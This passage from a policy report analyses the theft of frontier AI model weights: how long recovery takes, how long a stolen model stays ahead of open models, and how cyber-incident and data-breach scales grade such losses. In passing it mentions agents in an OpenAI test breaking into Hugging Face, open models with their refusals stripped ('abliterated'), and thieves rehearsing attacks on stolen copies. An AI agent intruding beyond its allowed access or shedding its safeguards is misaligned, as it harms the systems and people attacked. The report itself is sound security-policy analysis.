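In the other case, a well-equipped state takes the same file. If it sets aside 10,000 chips, it can run about 625 copies, each of which can answer many requests at once. Its engineers can study the weights for research methods and adapt the model to its own languages and equipment. It gains less from CB-1 help than a terrorist group would, because it already employs chemists and biologists. It may use the model to break into foreign networks and stay there quietly, so the countable damage could be close to zero for a year or more. The possible damage is still much larger than in the criminals' case, because the state can do everything they can and also use the model for spying, military work and faster AI research.

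The state is also likely to guard its copy, since every extra holder reduces its advantage. The criminals have an incentive to spread theirs, because they can sell the file to several buyers, one of which may be a state. If the ten of them fell out, one could also post it on a public file-sharing network. Even a developer that correctly identified a small gang as the thief would still not know who had the model a month later.

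## What can be recovered after a theft, and how long does it take?

A developer that doesn't know who has its model can still lock the intruder out, give customers a different model and warn the people at risk. These tasks start at different times and take anywhere from an afternoon to several years. A single recovery time would hide these differences, so it helps to measure recovery separately for each of five things that somebody might want back.

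| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Likely length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up | The victim detects the intrusion | The intruder has no way back in and staff can trust the systems again | Days to months |
| Replacing the model | The developer decides to withdraw the stolen version | Customers use a model with different weights | Hours for a switch to an existing model, weeks or months for a new one |
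| Restoring secrecy | A copy leaves the developer's control | Somebody can account for every copy | Usually endless |
| Exposure window | The thief copies the weights | An equally capable model is openly available | Roughly four to seven months for a newly released model |
| Strengthening defences | Defenders learn what the model can do | The model no longer gives an attacker much help | Weeks for one software flaw, years for some other defences |

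The exposure window starts whether or not anyone has noticed the theft, and it may be over before the victim starts cleaning up.

### Cleaning up and replacing the model

Cleaning up after a theft is ordinary security work. Staff cancel stolen passwords and keys, close the route the intruder used, rebuild any machine that may contain a hidden way back in, and search the logs for signs of what was taken. The developer still has its copy of the weights, so it can often keep serving customers throughout.

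There has been no confirmed theft of frontier weights, so the evidence on how long recovery takes comes from other attacks. Hugging Face stopped the agents from OpenAI's test within about three days of the first break-in. Fireworks suffered a second intrusion 18 days after it found the first, so it had to start the work again. The British Library needed about eleven weeks to put its main catalogue back online after a ransomware attack in October 2023, partly because the attackers had destroyed servers. Someone stealing weights has no reason to destroy anything, and doing so would expose the intrusion, so rebuilding should usually be quicker. A company that suspects a foreign intelligence agency may still decide to replace everything.

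Replacing the stolen model protects customers from attacks the thief has practiced on the stolen copy, but the thief can still use the copy. The quickest way is to move everyone to another model the developer already offers. This could take hours for a chat service, but businesses that have built software around the old model will need longer to test the new one. The developer can also train the stolen model further so that its weights no longer match the thief's. The retrained model may remain vulnerable to the same attacks, though, and nobody knows how much training would be enough to prevent this.

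A developer that wants an equal or better replacement may have to wait for its next release. In release dates collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out at intervals of 98, 28, 84 and 49 days, excluding specialized versions such as the one for coding. Anthropic's Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out at intervals of 111, 73 and 70 days. A successor would therefore often be ready within three months, and sooner if the theft happened late in the cycle. But companies work on several models at once, so training a substitute from scratch would probably take longer than these intervals. The thief may also have the successor if it was on the same servers.

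### Secrecy rarely comes back

In a few cases, a developer might recover stolen weights before anyone copies them. Suppose the police arrest a burglar just outside the building with the only stolen drive still in his bag. If he had no computer with him and the drive never left his possession, the developer can be fairly sure that no other copy exists. If the police caught him a day later, the developer could not be as sure, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original and the main evidence would be the burglar's word.

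Even companies that disagree about open-weight models agree that nobody can recall released weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models, concedes this and adds that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Anthropic refused to sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the same view.

A careful thief may keep the weights secret from everyone else for years, but the developer cannot control that. If a company is known to have a copy, a court can order the company to delete it, which may limit the harm, but nobody can check every backup.

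### How long does a stolen model stay special?

The exposure window lasts until others can get an equally capable model without stealing it. The best available guide to its length is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score so far, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not yet significantly better, and counted the days since that date.

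The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from randomly resampled test results. They used a generous standard, treating an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. When they required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

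General ability may not predict hacking ability well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones that needed some technical background to ones that needed more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

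The testers also ran the models on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. Together, the two tests gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

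Later estimates vary more. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that lag for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a much shorter lag on general ability. He looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each new open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because time had passed without a better open model appearing.

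The lag could also grow. Tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation might put Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this would also lengthen the exposure window for a stolen American model.

These lags start at a closed model's public release, so we subtract the time between release and theft to get the window. If open models are 180 days behind, the window is about 120 days for a model stolen 60 days after its release and about 240 days for one stolen 60 days before.

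### Why the lag of released models is a poor guide to unreleased ones

That last sum assumes that the developer releases the model on schedule and that open models then catch up at the usual speed. Both assumptions are doubtful for the models a thief would most want. A developer may hold a model back because it is unusually dangerous, which leaves no release date to count from. Its abilities may also be missing from every public comparison. Edwards and Emberson could include only models with enough public test results, and they warn that leading companies don't always release their best models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published new methods for attacking two encryption standards with a future quantum computer. An internal research version of Claude had found them, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). None of the existing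 figures show how long open models would take to match a model like that.

Progress also comes in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had ever measured, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its measured lag doesn't predict when open models will match them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 provided a partial test in July, when its general ability came close enough to the American frontier to alarm Silicon Valley. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A stolen model could therefore remain better than open models at breaking into browsers long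 after they had caught up on average.

Open developers may also catch up partly by distilling the closed models they are chasing. Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, a model that has never been on sale should take longer to match, because nobody outside the company can collect its answers to train on. His company has a commercial interest in that belief, and several Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

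Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its main index in October 2026 so that 60% of the score came from private questions or hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The gap was 26 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, did not count as open. The new index also counted practical work more heavily, so the secrecy of the questions explains only part of the change. Still, the wider gap is a reason to suspect that the true lag is longer than four months.

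Four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the recovery time for a model stolen soon after its release, but even seven months may be too short for an unreleased model with a sudden advance in a dangerous skill.

### How much harm fits into the window?

The length of the window is only half of the calculation. The other half is how much harm the stolen copy adds on each day. Let h₁(t) be the rate of harm t days after the theft, and let h₀(t) be the rate there would have been on the same day if nobody had stolen the model. If the window closes on day W, the excess harm E is

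E = ∫₀ᵂ [h₁(t) − h₀(t)] dt

The excess harm from a theft is the harm on each day minus what would have happened anyway, added up from the theft to the end of the window. The subtraction is necessary because criminals already have open models and skills of their own. Suppose ransomware would have cost hospitals €3 million a day without the theft and costs €4 million with it. The excess harm is then €1 million a day, or €120 million over a 120-day window.

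Now suppose the developer discovers the theft on day 60, a lag within the 32 to 91 days that OpenAI took to learn of the unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal. By then, half of the window has passed and the theft has cost €60 million. If warnings and better defences then halve the daily excess, the second half costs €30 million, bringing the total to €90 million. If the developer had discovered the theft on day 10, the same measures would have kept the total to €65 million (€10 million before the discovery and €55 million after it), a saving of €25 million.

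The harm is not always spread evenly over the window, though. The thief may need time to get the model running, or his advantage may fade as open models improve. The table compares three possible patterns of harm over the same window, before any response by the defenders. The amounts are invented and are in millions of euros.

| Pattern of excess harm | Total | Days 0–60 | Days 60–120 | Share gone by day 60 |
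|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1 a day | 120 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Nothing for 30 days, then 1 a day | 90 | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Starts at 1 a day and falls evenly to zero | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |

After the same amount of time, the developer can therefore still save more if the thief works slowly than if the thief works quickly. Nobody can draw these curves accurately for a real theft, least of all in the first week. The formula is still useful for comparing responses, because it shows what each could change. Faster detection leaves more of the window for a response, and warnings lower h₁. Cleaning up the developer's own network changes neither, unless the intruder would otherwise have come back for more.

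For a leak, the window ends on the day a different open model of equal ability would have appeared anyway. The leaked model itself doesn't count, because it is openly available at once and would make the window zero days. For the first LLaMA, the window was at most 137 days, the time between the leak and Meta's release of the better Llama 2.

### Is an outdated copy harmless?

Once the window closes, a stolen copy loses the value it had from being rare. The thief may even stop using it. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the older Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Even so, the developer can't assume that waiting is enough to recover from the theft.

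However, the harm done in the meantime remains. If criminals publish a patient's records in March, a better model released in July doesn't restore her privacy. A spy agency that used the stolen model to enter a foreign ministry's network can stay there with ordinary tools. Some of the damage may not have appeared yet. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that adversaries were collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Martin notes that some data collected today could still be damaging in ten years. If a thief used a stolen model to copy such files, the harm would date from the day he took them, even if he couldn't read them until the 2030s. A count of only the damage visible by day 120 would miss this harm.

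The thief can also keep improving the copy. Hobbyists did this with NovelAI's leaked models, and models derived from them were in use long after the originals were outdated. A state with enough chips could train a stolen model further on its own data, or use it to speed up work on the next one. If its engineers improved the copy by as much as open developers manage in two months, the copy would stay ahead of open models for about two months longer. Anything they learned from the weights about training would still be useful after the weights were obsolete.

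Finally, the excess harm can reach zero while the total harm is still rising. In the hospital example, losses were €3 million a day before the theft and €4 million after it. On day 120 a developer publishes an open model that is just as good at hacking, which gives every criminal group the capability that only one had before. Losses rise to €6 million a day, as they would have without the theft, so h₁ and h₀ are equal and the theft causes no further excess harm. The hospitals are still worse off than at any time during the window, and only better defences can end the danger.

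### How quickly can everyone else prepare?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. A theft takes this time away, at least against the thief. Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to update its systems and starts on the day a new closed model comes out. If an equally capable open model follows after six months, the hospitals are exposed to attackers using it for three months. If somebody steals the closed model on its first day, the hospitals are exposed to the thief for all nine months.

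A single software flaw can be repaired quickly, but users may be slow to install the repair. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a repair for a Windows flaw that the NSA had been secretly exploiting. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool the NSA had used, which had been stolen. On 12 May, 59 days after the repair came out, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry worm, which locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. Many organisations had still not installed the repair. A stolen model could find many new flaws, and defenders would have to repeat this process for each one.

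Biological defences take longer. Amodei argues in his post for Anthropic that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas defence would take several years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The programme had its first authorised vaccine about seven months after its launch in May 2020, but producing and giving enough doses took much longer, and it dealt with only one known virus. Amodei's concern about attackers is unproven, since nobody has shown that a current model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly.

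Replacing encryption is also slow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that backed the American government's call for an upgrade in December 2026. A new standard protects messages from the day people start using it, but it can't protect encrypted files that somebody copied earlier, so those files remain at risk indefinitely.

Defenders also need to know what to prepare for. If the stolen model was never public, they can't start preparing until the developer tells people what it can do, however long the thief has had it.

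### If open models are nearly as good, does theft matter?

A thief who steals a model has an advantage only until anyone can download an equally capable one. That might take four months, but if such a model is already available, the thief gains almost nothing. People who think this advantage matters little can point out that open models already work without effective safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed their refusals, and the founder of the security company Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. On this view, a company that spends heavily on guarding its weights protects its profits more than the public.

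The open letter that Microsoft organised, dated 24 July 2026, gives this position some support. It urged American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, while the Trump administration was considering action against open models. More than 70 companies signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which joined later. The signatories argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company can. They added that relying only on closed models is not safe either, because these "can be breached".

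The letter contains nothing else on theft. The signatories never claimed that theft matters little. To reach that conclusion, one would have to add that if so many companies can accept the permanent release of models a few months behind the frontier, the unauthorised release of a frontier model can't be a catastrophe. The programmer who writes as antirez goes further than the letter in one respect, since he considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading company, perhaps while it tests a new model.

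The companies' case for openness depends on everybody having the model, so it fits theft badly. A hospital's security team can run an openly released model just as its attackers can, but after a secret theft the attackers have the model and the hospital doesn't, which is the imbalance the signatories wanted to avoid. Their argument applies better to a leak, where defenders can also download the file if they are legally able to. Even then, it assumes that defenders gain as much as attackers from equal access. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants companies to test for it before release. Both sides have a financial interest in the question, since Nvidia, which signed, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

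A developer that publishes weights can also test the model first and withhold it if the results are bad, but a thief may steal a model that was withheld because it failed those tests. Expecting trouble to start inside a leading company is no reason to worry less about theft, because an unreleased model would be stolen from such a company.

If an open model already matches the stolen one in every dangerous skill, misuse of the stolen model's abilities adds almost no harm, and a large emergency response would waste money. But even when the model's abilities are ordinary, anyone with the exact weights can rehearse attacks on an identical copy, which remains a danger until the developer replaces the model. They can also recover private text that the model memorised, and that danger lasts for as long as the text is valuable.

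## How do general cyber-incident scales grade a loss that cannot be undone?

In the United States, much of the vocabulary for grading security incidents comes from the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in August 2012 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The guide advised teams with limited staff to rate each incident on three factors and use the ratings to decide what to handle first, rather than taking incidents in the order they arrive.

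### Three ratings from 2012

| Rating | What it measures | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | How far the organisation can still provide its services | None, Low, Medium, High |
| Information impact | What kind of information somebody accessed, took, changed or deleted | None, Privacy Breach, Proprietary Breach, Integrity Loss |
| Recoverability | The time and resources that recovery needs | Regular, Supplemented, Extended, Not Recoverable |

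Functional impact is Low if every user still has every critical service but the organisation works less efficiently. It is Medium if some users have lost a critical service and High if all users have. A team can choose more than one kind of breach for information impact.

Recoverability is Regular if the team can predict how long recovery will take and already has the staff and equipment it needs. It is Supplemented if the team can predict the time but needs more resources, and Extended if nobody can predict the time and the team needs outside help. The last level, Not Recoverable, means that recovery is impossible. NIST's example is an incident in which sensitive data is taken and posted publicly.

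The first three levels therefore depend more on how predictable recovery is than on how long it takes. A repair that will certainly take six months is Regular if the company already has the people for it, while one that might take two days or two months is Extended.

Suppose an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model, and the developer finds out three weeks later. The chat service kept running, so the functional impact is None. The information impact is Proprietary Breach, the same as for a stolen sales forecast, though the developer might add Privacy Breach if the model had memorised personal details. The incident is Not Recoverable unless somebody can retrieve the only stolen copy.

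Only the last rating looks alarming, and a staff phone list posted on a public website would get the same rating. None of the three measures covers what a thief can do with the stolen file. NIST tells teams to consider the likely future loss of service as well as the current one, and any partner organisations whose data was involved. That advice could still miss a hospital that criminals later attack with the model, because the hospital may never have bought a service from the developer or given it any data.

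A single recoverability rating also combines the five recovery clocks described earlier. After this theft, cleaning up the network might be rated Regular even though restoring secrecy is impossible. Unless the team writes down which kind of recovery it is rating, two careful people could choose opposite ends of the scale.

NIST replaced the guide in April 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new edition still expects organisations to prioritise incidents, but it has no table of impact or recoverability levels. The details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for NIST to keep them current in one fixed document. Nelson and colleagues also note that recovery usually took a day or two when NIST wrote the old guide and now often takes weeks or months.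 The old ratings remain mainly in the rules of organisations that copied them.

### Is it worth working on a loss that nobody can recover?

In 2012, NIST advised limiting the effort put into unrecoverable incidents. If sensitive information is no longer confidential, NIST saw little sense in a team continuing to "spend limited resources on an elongated incident handling cycle", unless the work would prevent a similar incident. Incidents that had stopped important services and were easy to fix were the best candidates for immediate action. After a large public data leak, the team could hand part of the work to a more strategic group, which would plan how to prevent the next breach and how to alert the people affected.

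For many data leaks, it makes sense to move staff to problems they can fix once they can do nothing more about the leak. If somebody posts the home addresses of 40,000 former students, the university can close the security hole, ask the website to delete the list and write to everyone on it. After that, six engineers could study the incident for another month without making any of the addresses secret again, while a broken payroll server went unrepaired.

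The same reasoning works less well for weights, because the thief has to keep running the model to benefit from it. Running it takes chips and skilled staff, which gives other people a chance to interfere. A cloud company may be able to find and close the account running the model, and police may be able to seize a rented server. Software companies can also fix the flaws the model is likely to find. These measures cannot restore secrecy, but they can reduce the harm that follows, as early discovery did in the hospital example.

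NIST's example of an unrecoverable incident is data already posted publicly, which resembles a leak. After a theft, the thief may be the only person with the stolen copy, so responders can still try to prevent its sale or publication. A team that slows down after choosing Not Recoverable could miss the chance for an arrest that would have kept the model off a file-sharing network.

Responders can do less if the thief is a state with its own data centre, because no cloud company can close its account and no foreign police force can enter the building. The developer can still replace the public version of the model and warn likely targets. NIST's strategic group would be well suited to this work, and under NIST's table, teams should launch an investigation when an incident is Not Recoverable. The weakness in this approach is that it assumes such an incident can wait behind others.

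### Eight factors and one score

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian federal agencies deal with attacks. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect on 1 April 2017, require these agencies to report an incident within one hour of their main security team identifying it. Agencies give their best estimates at first and correct them later. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. Everyone else reports voluntarily, so the guidelines don't require a private AI developer to report the theft or leak of its own model.

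CISA adopted NIST's three ratings and added levels to two of them. Functional impact now has eight levels, from no impact to the loss of a critical service. Information impact also has eight, including one for a suspected but unconfirmed loss. CISA kept the four recoverability levels but left out NIST's instruction to launch an investigation.

CISA's website still carried the guidelines in January 2025, but it is unclear whether they remain in force in late 2026. NIST's new edition did not automatically cancel them, because CISA's document sets out all the levels itself.

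The risk rating comes from the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. CISA combines the three ratings with five more factors: what the attacker did, where in the network this happened, who the attacker was, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and the "potential impact" on the country. The OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states, describes the calculation as a weighted average. Each factor gets a score xᵢ and a weight wᵢ. If the weights add up to 1 and each factor runs from 0 to 100, the total is

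S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈

The total, also between 0 and 100, determines a priority level with its own colour.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Emergency (black) | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
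| High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one of these or on public confidence |
| Medium (yellow) | May have such an impact |
| Low (green) | Unlikely to have one |
| Baseline, minor (blue) | Highly unlikely to have one |
| Baseline, negligible (white) | Unconfirmed or trivial |

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* is a public calculator that lets organisations try the method with their own scoring weights. US-CERT, the federal team that handled incident reports before CISA took over, described the calculator's settings as "notional" and different from the government's own, so nobody outside the government can use it to reproduce an official score.

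### How an average hides the worst factor

An example with invented numbers can show how the method works. Suppose all eight factors have the same weight and the levels of each rating are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, in the order CISA lists them. "Proprietary information breach" is the fourth of eight levels, so it gets 43.

The first incident is the silent theft from the frontier developer. In the second, an attacker wipes the same company's main servers, and the chat service is down for two days until staff restore it from backups. The attacker achieves his aim in both incidents, so his actions score 100 each time. The other four factors depend on the victim, the attacker and the part of the network, which are the same in both incidents, so each factor gets the same score of 50 in both.

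| Factor | Silent theft of weights | Two-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 14 (no impact to services) | 100 (denial of critical services) |
| Information impact | 43 (proprietary breach) | 100 (destruction of a critical system) |
| Recoverability | 100 (not recoverable) | 0 (regular) |
| What the attacker did | 100 | 100 |
| Location in the network | 50 | 50 |
| Type of attacker | 50 | 50 |
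| Dependence of other sectors | 50 | 50 |
| Potential impact | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | **57** | **62.5** |

The outage scores higher than the theft, although the outage ends within two days and the theft cannot be undone. Because the eight factors are weighted equally, no single factor can change the total by more than 12.5 points. If the theft kept its two low ratings and every other factor were at its maximum, it would score at most 82.

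The theft would get the higher score if recoverability counted for more than about 1.4 times as much as each of the other factors, and the government's real scoring system may weight it that heavily. But more weight on recoverability would also raise the score of the staff phone list, which is just as unrecoverable. How much irreversibility matters depends on what was lost, yet a weighted sum adds the same number of points for an irreversible loss whether the lost item is a phone list or a model that can break into browsers.

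Averaging helps on the first day, when some entries are likely to be wrong, because one person's panicky guess about the attacker can't by itself turn a minor incident into an emergency. But early uncertainty also lowers the theft's score. If staff only suspect that data was taken, and choose Extended because they can't yet tell whether recovery is possible, the score falls from 57 to 49. A federal team that receives many reports a week may accept this to get fewer false alarms, but it would then be slow to recognise a rare incident in which one extreme factor is correct and the rest hardly matter.

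CISA defines "potential impact" as the national impact of a total loss of service from the affected organisation, so this factor doesn't measure the danger of a stolen model. If a large AI company went offline, many of its customers could switch to a competitor within days, so the potential impact might be modest. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability wouldn't affect this factor, because the rating concerns what the model can do in somebody else's hands.

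The priority levels fit a theft better than the score does. They are defined by what an incident is likely to cause, so an official using only the definitions could reasonably call the theft of Astra's weights Severe on the first day. The calculated score might put it lower. Before the scoring system, officials had little except such definitions to go on. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (Harry and Gallagher, 2017) criticized the presidential directive behind the scale for offering no standard way to decide where an incident belonged on it. Calculating a score makes these decisions more consistent, but the factors used in the calculation leave out what the stolen model can do.

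The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* uses the scale to give all departments a common view of how urgently to respond, how senior the coordinators should be and how much to invest in the response. If an incident at a federal agency reaches High, CISA suggests that the agency declare it a major incident, which the agency must report to Congress within seven days. An agency that lost a model's weights could miss this prompt if the incident was rated below High because the agency's own services kept running.

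For newly discovered software flaws, CISA uses a decision tree instead of an average. The answers to a few questions lead to one of four decisions, the mildest of which is Track, meaning the flaw needs no action for now. In a tree, a single answer can give a case the highest or lowest grade, whatever the other answers are. CISA's questions are about flaws, so its tree can't grade a theft, but a tree written for thefts would avoid the averaging problem.

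### What if nothing stops working?

Some newer rules give more weight to how long a service is down. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report "major" incidents since January 2025. Its thresholds include more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function, more than 100,000 affected clients, and costs above €100,000. An incident that affects critical services and passes two of the thresholds is usually major.

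An AI developer isn't a financial firm, but a bank could lose weights that a developer had given it, as one of Mistral's customers did with miqu. If an intruder quietly copied a closed model from the bank's servers, the bank would record no downtime and no affected clients. It would probably still have to report the theft, because under DORA an attacker's access to a firm's systems is enough to make an incident major if it may lead to a loss of data.

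DORA therefore classifies the theft as major but doesn't grade it further, because it has no higher category. A three-hour payment app outage that affects 150,000 customers gets the same label. The regulator would have to read the bank's description to learn that the outage ended the same afternoon, while the theft might affect people for years.

China's national measures for reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, grade incidents on four levels. An incident can reach the highest level if it shuts down critical infrastructure completely for more than six hours, exposes the personal information of more than 100 million people, or causes direct losses of more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million). A theft that only copied a Chinese AI company's model weights would cause no outage and expose no personal information, so of these three criteria only the third could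 apply. Whether it did would depend on whether the company may count the cost of developing the model as a loss, even though it still has the model. If the company can count only the investigators' fees, its losses are unlikely to come close to 100 million yuan.

The Chinese measures also cover stolen data that gravely threatens national security, so a theft of weights could reach the highest level without any outage. But this rule has no numerical threshold like the one for outages. Officials who would agree that a power company was down for seven hours may still disagree about whether a stolen model threatens the country, especially if nobody has tested what it can do.

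A scale can include future harm and still miss most of the danger from stolen weights. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, has a method for grading cyber-attacks on the power system before they cause an outage. Its *Supporting document CACS methodology* bases an attack's potential impact on the equipment the attack reaches and the processes that equipment supports. The method therefore measures only the hazard that the power system will stop working. Like CISA's potential impact, it covers what the victim might lose the use of but not what a thief might gain.

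Scales based on cost also have difficulty with losses that appear late or are hard to trace. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation, ranks incidents from 1 to 5 using factors such as the affected population and the financial impact, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). In October 2025 it put the attack that stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories in category 3, with an estimated cost of £1.9 billion. The cars that the company didn't build were easy to count, but after a silent theft of weights there may be almost nothing to count for months. Later losses will add to the total only if somebody can trace them to the stolen model.

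The British government's categories leave more room for danger that hasn't yet caused damage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls an attack "significant", its category 3, if it has a serious impact on a large organisation or on local government, or if it poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services. An attack can meet the second condition before it causes any disruption or financial loss. If the NCSC believed that a thief would use a stolen model against ministries or power companies, it could take charge of the response on the first day, usually with the National Crime Agency. The definition has no test for a "considerable" risk, so the decision would depend on how much the NCSC knew about the model and the thief.

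## Do notification tiers built for personal data fit stolen weights?

A notification tier is a class of incident with its own deadline and list of people to inform. The best-known tiers come from data protection law. An AI company with European users has to follow the European tiers wherever it is based, so they may apply to the theft of its model even if they don't suit that kind of incident.

### Who hears about a data breach, and when?

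The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sorts breaches by risk, and Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide to the procedure, describes three levels. If a breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk, the company only has to record it internally. If there is a risk, the company must also notify the data protection authority. If the risk is likely to be high, it must tell the people affected as well.

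The American notification rule for health records, part of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), depends partly on how many people a breach affects. HIPAA covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so an AI developer falls under the rule only when it handles patient data for one of them.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Data protection authority | 72 hours after the company becomes aware, where feasible | Any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
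| GDPR, Article 34 | The people affected | Without undue delay | The risk to them is likely to be high |
| HIPAA | The patients | 60 days after discovery at the latest | Any breach of unsecured records, unless the probability of a compromise is low |
| HIPAA | Federal health department | 60 days after discovery at the latest | 500 people or more |
| HIPAA | Federal health department | 60 days after the end of the calendar year | Fewer than 500 people |
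| HIPAA | Local news media | 60 days after discovery at the latest | More than 500 residents of one state |

The 500-person threshold can move the reporting deadline by almost a year. Suppose two clinics each discover a breach on 2 January 2026. The clinic that lost the records of 500 patients must report to the health department by 3 March 2026, while the one that lost 499 records has until 1 March 2027. Both must write to their patients within 60 days.

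Article 33 of the GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, lets a company notify the regulator after the 72-hour deadline if it gives reasons for the delay. It also requires a processor, a firm that handles data for another, to inform its client without undue delay. Fireworks was in that position when it warned Notion.

### The EU may soon require fewer reports

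The European Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and concentrating on higher-risk incidents, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept both the 96 hours and the higher threshold, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Neither change is law yet. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin only once the Parliament had adopted its position.

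The extra day probably matters less than the threshold. Hickman, a lawyer quoted in White & Case (2026), welcomed the longer deadline but expected it to make very little difference for most companies, because a first report contains little detail either way. The new threshold would reverse the default. A company now has to report unless a risk is unlikely, but under the proposal it would have to report only if a high risk is likely. LexBlog (2025) also emphasises this contrast.

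Suppose a developer finds an intruder on a server that holds sensitive records and thinks there is a 30% chance that he copied them. The developer should report under the current rule, because the risk would be hard to call unlikely. Under the proposed rule it could probably avoid reporting, since a high risk would have to be likely. The GDPR gives no percentages, and regulators might expect a report anyway if the possible harm were serious enough.

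The Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would keep the duty to document unreported breaches. It would also have the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities, list circumstances in which a breach is likely to carry a high risk and circumstances in which it is not. The EDPB could put the theft of model weights on one of these lists, so that each developer would not have to decide whether the risk is high during the first three or four days.

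### Are weights personal data at all?

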